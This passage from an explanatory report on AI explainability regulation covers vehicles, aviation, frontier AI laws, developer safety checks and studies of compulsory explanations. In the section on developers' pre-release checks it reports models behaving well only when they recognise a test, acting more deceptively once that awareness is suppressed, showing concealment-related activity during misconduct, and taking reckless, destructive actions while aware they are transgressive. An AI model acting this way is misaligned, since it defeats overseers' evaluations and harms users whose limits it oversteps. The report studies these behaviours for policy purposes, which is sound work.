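This shows how much depended on the reviewers, but it isn't an error rate, because the AI may have passed them requests that were merely unclear. Officials sent compliance demands to four of the six companies supplying the AI, over late decisions, apparently inaccurate denials and a website that wasn't ready. All three complaints concern performance, and officials could find the problems without examining a model.

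### Cars and aircraft

Regulators judge automated vehicles mainly by how they drive. The US federal government lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles and has required reports of certain crashes involving automated driving since 2021. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles involve tests, incident reports and an audit of the manufacturer's safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for the roads it will use). Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024, automated vehicles are meant to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and a company is answerable for how the vehicles drive. A manufacturer can meet standards like these with a neural network that nobody can interpret.

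In October 2023, California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars after one of the company's robotaxis dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The state said that the vehicles weren't safe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Engineers later determined that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and tried to pull over. The state had not asked for an explanation of the neural network before acting, and a better explanation would not have resolved either complaint.

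Tests have trouble with rare accidents. Suppose a fleet drives n miles and the true rate of fatal crashes is r per mile. The chance of seeing none is about e^(−rn), so to be 95% confident that the rate is below r, the fleet needs a clean record over

n = −ln(0.05) / r

miles. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked this out in 2016 for the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and got about 275 million miles. If the company then changes the software substantially, it is unclear how many of those miles still count. Regulators can learn sooner from minor crashes and simulations, but only by assuming that these predict the fatal ones. An understanding of how the software makes decisions would help to justify that assumption.

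EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has gone further by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Their main elements include explainability, technical robustness and human oversight. EASA would grade systems by how much authority they have, and a second proposal would connect the specifications to existing aviation rules, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

EASA's guidance distinguishes between the explanations different people need. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need enough detail to find out why a system failed, and may have months to do it. A pilot whose system recommends diverting to another airport needs a reason she can use at once. In a 2026 paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA said the level of explanation should be "fit for the safety and operational context". It said people need information about a system's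 intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. It didn't list the system's inner workings, so this too is mostly a demand for explainability.

Interpretability is a particular concern in aviation because developers of conventional aircraft software show that each part of the code meets a stated requirement. They can't do that for a neural network, because nobody wrote its parameters to meet separate requirements. EASA's proposed solution relies heavily on checking the training data and the learning process, and explanations are only one part of it. If these proposals become binding in their current form, a developer could fail to get approval because a pilot can't make sense of a system's output. That would be a clearer case of effective demand than anything in the rules for cars.

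### What frontier AI laws require

The EU's AI Act sets binding duties for developers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary guide to meeting them, and its chapter on safety and security applies only to the most advanced models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called this chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure such models. The chapter makes model evaluations "integral along the entire model lifecycle". It also mentions transparency into a model's chain of thought, which is close to interpretability, as an example of an emerging safeguard that a company might use, but the code doesn't require it.

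The requirement could grow without any change to the text. Companies that sign the code recognise that they will often have to adopt at least the state of the art. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes a further duty to use evaluation methods that minimise deception by the model. Ordinary tests do this poorly if a model can tell that it is being tested. If looking inside the model becomes the accepted solution, the Commission could argue that signatories have to do it. Nobody knows how strictly the Commission will read the code, because its powers to request information, gain access to models or recall them start only in August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

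California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, doesn't list interpretability among developers' duties. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report critical safety incidents. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Developers can choose how to look for such deception, and those that examine only a model's behaviour may find less to report than those that also examine its internals.

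New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also doesn't mention interpretability. It too requires developers to publish frameworks, and it gives them 72 hours to report a serious incident. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds annual independent audits from 2028, which Morrison Foerster describes as a first for a US state. The law doesn't make interpretability a condition of releasing a model either. Audits might lead to more scrutiny of a developer's evidence, but an auditor can confirm that a company followed its safety procedures without knowing how the model works.

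Federal policy treats interpretability as a subject for research. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 says that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, and that this unpredictability makes advanced AI hard to use in defence and wherever lives are at stake. The plan proposes a research programme led by the Defense Department's research agency. Although the government buys a great deal of AI, the plan doesn't require agencies to stop buying models that nobody can interpret, or developers to use the results of the research.

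### What developers look for before release

Some of the strongest demand for interpretability of frontier models comes from inside Anthropic, a company that makes them. Anthropic uses interpretability in the safety assessments in its system cards, which are long reports on what a new model can do and how it behaved in tests. The card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model announced in April 2026, includes an extensive assessment of this kind.

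The researchers used sparse autoencoders and other tools to separate the model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. *White-Box Interpretability*, part of an online summary of the card, gives examples such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". These are labels for patterns of activity and don't show that the model feels shame. When the model did something it wasn't supposed to do, the researchers regularly found that concepts related to rule violation and concealment were active. According to *Section 4a* of the same summary, this happened even when the model's written reasoning showed no sign of either.

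They also suppressed the internal patterns associated with the model's awareness of being evaluated. The model then behaved more deceptively, and the effect was larger than in other recent models. Some of its good behaviour in tests therefore seems to have depended on recognising that it was being tested. Researchers would have struggled to learn this from its behaviour alone, so the finding is one of the best arguments for using interpretability before release.

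Anthropic has also made interpretability part of a deployment decision. Before making Mythos Preview available in internal tools that let the model act on its own, the company gave staff from several teams, including interpretability, 24 hours to test the model's alignment. They could object, though at an early stage and with little time.

The company then withheld the model from general release, but for a different reason. *Claude Mythos*, a review of the system card, explains that Mythos Preview was so good at finding exploitable flaws in software that releasing it would have helped attackers. Tests of the model's capabilities were enough to establish this.

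Its successors, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, show that a worrying internal finding may change little. Anthropic writes in their card that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicate that it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. This is disturbing because it suggests the model doesn't simply misunderstand what people allow it to do. Anthropic released the models anyway, having judged their overall behaviour better than that of most earlier Claude models.

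The next pair, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, are the same underlying model. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that Fable, the public version, differs by having classifiers, separate programs that screen for misuse. The company decides who can use Mythos, the more dangerous version, and filters Fable, and neither precaution requires understanding the model.

No developer is publicly known to have cancelled or postponed a release because of interpretability findings. But a company might not announce a postponement, and findings may have led to changes in training, which outsiders rarely hear about. Although Anthropic has an interest in presenting its research as useful, it has published findings that make its own models look worse, which it had no legal duty to do. Its demand for this research therefore seems sincere, even if releases don't yet depend on it.

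### When regulators accept tests instead of explanations

Regulators tend to accept tests when failures appear fairly soon and can be counted. For example, officials can compare crashes across fleets and suspend a fleet with a bad record. Regulators also have to rely on tests when nobody has time to read an explanation, which is why the FDA won't exempt software for emergencies. They ask for explanations when a doctor or pilot has to decide whether to overrule the machine, and when investigators need to find the cause of an accident too rare to study statistically.

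By this reasoning, frontier models should face some of the strongest demands for interpretability. Their worst accidents would be extremely rare, so a developer, like a car company, would need an impractical number of trials without an accident to rule them out. The trials would also be weak evidence of safety if the model could recognise them as tests.

Legislators still rely on tests and disclosure because they have no better requirement to put in a statute. A law can require a company to run an evaluation or report an incident within 72 hours, and officials can check whether it did. They have no comparable way to check whether a developer understands its model, which is partly why even Amodei does not yet want the law to require that understanding.

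## What is produced when an explanation is required

Officials can easily check whether a company has sent an explanation, but checking whether it was useful is much harder. A few researchers have examined what people receive or produce when explanations are compulsory, and found that the explanations are mostly poor, often for reasons that have little to do with the model's complexity.

### Customers who asked their insurers

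Between December 2018 and May 2021, researchers had 26 customers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden write to their home insurers, one customer per company. Each cited the GDPR's right to meaningful information about automated decisions and asked how the insurer had set the premium. They said they would accept either formulas or a description in words.

Of the 26 insurers, 24 replied (92%), and 21 named at least one factor that affected the price, most often the customer's address. Only four explained how they used any of these factors. For example, a Danish insurer wrote that it charges less in neighbourhoods where burglary is rare. None of the replies seemed complete. The researchers found no explicit example of the kind of explanation that the CJEU later suggested, in which the company tells the customer how different data would have changed the result.

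Many insurers cited business secrets. One Finnish company argued that a price is an offer, not a decision, and another argued that an employee makes the final decision. They may have been right that Article 22 didn't apply, in which case the insurers told their customers more than they had to. The researchers were confident that only three companies had broken the GDPR, two by not answering and one by taking too long.

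Model complexity probably explains little of this vagueness. Insurers were not using AI extensively at the time, so most of these premiums presumably came from formulas that the companies' staff could read. An insurer with a fully interpretable model can still send a customer just a list of factors.

Data protection authorities had a similar impression of companies in general. *The right of access in automated decision-making* (Custers and Heijne, 2022) surveyed the authorities of 30 European countries, and 21 replied. Only ten could say whether companies that receive such requests usually describe how their algorithms work, and three of those ten said yes. Yet 69% of the authorities that answered a separate question considered such a description essential.

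Few people complain to the authorities. Only the Maltese and Spanish authorities mentioned complaints about this right, one each. In the Spanish case, a bank had refused a man a credit card and given him an incomplete answer, and the authority ordered the bank to complete it. The survey and the insurance requests predate the CJEU's 2025 ruling, so companies may reply differently now.

### Developers who had to write explanations

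Nahar, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, gave 194 graduate students a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4, using a photograph of the eye and the patient's age and gender. The students had to explain both the system in general and individual results. They had some basic training in explanation methods, then about eight hours for the task. Most of them (63%) had done an internship, research or a job in data science.

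In the first experiment, 124 students each received one of six versions of a policy and assessed their own compliance with it. Each version combined a short or long text with one of two stated purposes (preserving people's dignity or helping people work with AI) or with no stated purpose. The short text came from the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. It required plain-language documentation of how the system works, notice that it is in use, the name of whoever is responsible for it, and clear explanations of outcomes. The long text added specific requirements, such as describing the system's limitations, listing the personal data behind a decision, and writing at an eighth-grade reading level (about age 13).

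The wording of the policy made little difference. Students tended to report the model's accuracy even when their policy did not require it, but they rarely named the organisation responsible, which every version required. To explain individual results, 98% marked the parts of the photograph that had influenced the model. Most used Anchors (63%) or LIME (19%), which the course had taught, and 8% used SHAP. Almost half of these explanations left out what the marked areas meant. One student printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers.

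Tjaden (2025), in *The Balancing Act of Policies in Developing Machine Learning Explanations*, compared these 124 students' claims with their work and found that they tended to claim they had complied even when they had not. Of those with the short policy, 58% claimed that their explanation served the policy's purpose, compared with 28% of those with the long one, although only the long policy called for evidence of this. Many did admit, however, that they didn't know how to write in plain language.

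In the second experiment, 70 students all received the long list of requirements, and their grades depended on meeting them. Compliance rose for almost every requirement. The researchers had dropped the rule about naming the responsible organisation, and compliance with that rule didn't change, which suggests that the grading caused the other improvements. Even so, nobody in either experiment complied fully. In the second, only 20% of the students reported the personal data used, and 47% explained how to report misuse or harm.

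Grading had much less effect on the quality of the explanations. The researchers judged that 88% of all solutions would probably baffle anyone without machine learning expertise, and the second group did little better than the first. The one clear improvement was that more students considered how people would use the system, for instance by telling patients what to do next.

Only four explanations of individual results met the eighth-grade standard, but the standard itself is a crude one. The researchers measured it with the Flesch-Kincaid formula:

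grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

One of the few handouts they praised told the patient, "Your eye scan shows proliferative diabetic retinopathy, a serious condition." This sentence has 10 words and 25 syllables, so its grade is

0.39 × 10 + 11.8 × 2.5 − 15.59 ≈ 17.8

which is postgraduate level. Without the name of the disease, the grade falls to 5.7. A regulator who enforced the formula strictly could reject a helpful handout and accept a useless one written in short words.

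The researchers judged the explanations themselves and did not test them with nurses or patients. A company would also have more medical expertise than these students had, but the Norwegian developers of the cerebral palsy system could consult clinicians and still misjudged their needs until they watched them work. The medical professionals whom Nahar and colleagues consulted wanted less information than even the best handouts contained. They would have left out the marked photograph or replaced it with pictures of the disease at different stages. A patient does not need an explanation of the model to decide whether to see a specialist.

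### Lawyers who judged explanations of a refused loan

An applicant who wants to challenge a bank needs more than that. State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, asked legal experts on the GDPR to imagine that they were advising a bank that had refused a loan. Nine completed a questionnaire, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews. The bank's model was a random forest that was right about 81.5% of the time. Everyone saw a SHAP chart of the model as a whole and two of three explanations of the individual decision:

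- a SHAP chart for the applicant
- two altered versions of her application that the model would have approved, produced by a method called DiCE
- the rule behind the refusal and a rule that would have led to approval, produced by a method called LORE

The experts found the chart of the whole model the least useful, because it contained nothing about the applicant. They also struggled with the SHAP chart of her case, which one called "too difficult for me". A small majority thought the altered applications would help her contest the decision, but most doubted that she could use them to check whether it was lawful and fair. One expert thought the altered applications would please a customer who wanted to reapply but would not help anyone assess the risk of discrimination.

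Several experts wanted text alongside the charts, and some also wanted a justification. An applicant who learns that she was refused partly because she had recently moved house may still want to know why a bank is entitled to hold that against her. No explanation method can provide that justification, because it isn't in the model. Similarly, a readable scorecard can show that an applicant loses ten points for a recent move without showing that the deduction is fair.

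State and colleagues could not conclude that any of the methods complies with the GDPR. Their sample was small, and the experts saw nearly raw output from research software, which a bank would presumably tidy up. But the altered applications closely resemble what the CJEU has since suggested, so a bank could follow that suggestion and still leave the applicant unable to tell whether the refusal was lawful.

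### The cost of using only permitted reasons

Lawmakers could avoid part of this problem by requiring models to rely only on reasons that the law accepts. Kenny and Shah (2024), in *Regulation of Language Models With Interpretability*, estimated how much accuracy would be lost. They used BERT, a small language model from 2018, to read descriptions of car accidents and decide whether the insured driver was liable, partly liable or not liable. They then made it base its decision on eight concepts chosen by an expert, such as whether the other driver had taken defensive action. The expert also fixed the direction in which each concept could count.

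Accuracy fell from 68.68% to 60.75% on the accident reports and from 84.16% to 77.41% on a public set of beer reviews, for an average loss of

(7.93 + 6.75) / 2 = 7.34 percentage points

This stricter version best recognised the permitted concepts. Another version lost only 2.4 points on the accident reports, but it ranked the right concept first for just 20% of labelled sentences, compared with 46% for the stricter version. The model thus lost less accuracy when it followed the permitted reasons less closely. Even 46% is low, though the people who labelled the sentences agreed only 61% of the time.

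In a pilot study, eight insurance employees judged accident reports slightly faster with the restricted model's help than without AI, averaging 110 seconds instead of 123. But three of the eight were slower, and the group was too small to establish much. Kenny and Shah think the lost accuracy will often be worth accepting, because companies can't otherwise use language models in many sensitive settings. But companies already use opaque models in lending and medicine, so many of them would see no benefit in return for the lost accuracy.

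The 7-point loss comes from one method applied to an old model. The readable network in *XNNTab* usually lost much less on tabular data, but it could learn its own features, whereas Kenny and Shah's model had to use concepts people had chosen in advance.

### Why a firm might prefer an opaque model

A firm also has to consider what an auditor might find. Lambin and Raizonville (2022), in *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits*, built an economic model of a firm that chooses how explainable to make its algorithm. The firm tries to minimise

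C(x) + Ψ(x, p) + (1 − p) × m × η(x) × F

where x is the algorithm's explainability and p is the probability that it does nothing wrong. C is the cost of changing the algorithm's explainability. Ψ is the cost of compliance, which falls as explainability rises because the firm can find its own mistakes more easily. The last part is the expected fine, where m is the probability of an audit, η(x) is the probability that an audit detects misconduct, and F is the fine.

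Suppose the fine is £10 million, half of all firms are audited, and the algorithm has a 20% chance of doing something wrong. If auditors would detect misconduct in an opaque algorithm 30% of the time, the expected fine is

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 × £10 million = £300,000

If they would detect it 90% of the time in an explainable one, the expected fine rises to £900,000. To bring it below £300,000, the firm would have to use its better understanding to cut the chance of misconduct from 20% to less than 7%. Otherwise, explainability saves the firm money only if the savings on compliance exceed the increase in the expected fine.

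Audits always encourage firms to invest in explainability when it doesn't help the auditors, but when it helps them a lot, firms may deliberately make their algorithms harder to understand. Requiring firms to disclose how explainable their algorithms are can then backfire, because the regulator has a reason to audit the explainable ones, where it is most likely to find something. Lambin and Raizonville conclude that in such cases a minimum standard of explainability, or even no regulation, may work better than audits.

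The argument is purely theoretical, and nobody knows how many firms think this way. But it gives regulators a reason to prefer audits that work equally well on opaque models, since a firm can't escape these by making its algorithm harder to read. Such audits include comparing outcomes for men and women or rerunning applications with one detail changed.

### Stricter rules, better methods and better-equipped supervisors

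The student experiments are the only direct test here of stricter wording, and in them a longer policy achieved little. Enforcement made students include more of the required information, but most of their explanations were still unsuitable for their readers. The CJEU interpreted an existing law more strictly, so insurers can no longer refuse to explain just by citing business secrets, though they can still argue that a price is not a decision.

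Better explanation methods would not have helped most of the insurers' customers, because their insurers could probably have explained more already. The students' main difficulty was working out what a nurse or patient needed. Nahar and colleagues propose more concrete official guidance, training in which developers try their explanations on users, and language models that criticise drafts. They haven't tested these proposals. A current language model could easily put a handout into plain English, but rewording wouldn't correct a false explanation.

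Better tools, such as those planned in the Bank for International Settlements' Project Noor, might help supervisors catch more false explanations. A supervisor who can rerun a bank's model could spot a refusal letter that misstates the effect of an applicant's debts or income. Banks might then write more accurate letters, but that is still a prediction. Supervisors would also have to read the letters as an applicant would, because an explanation can pass such a test and still not help the applicant.
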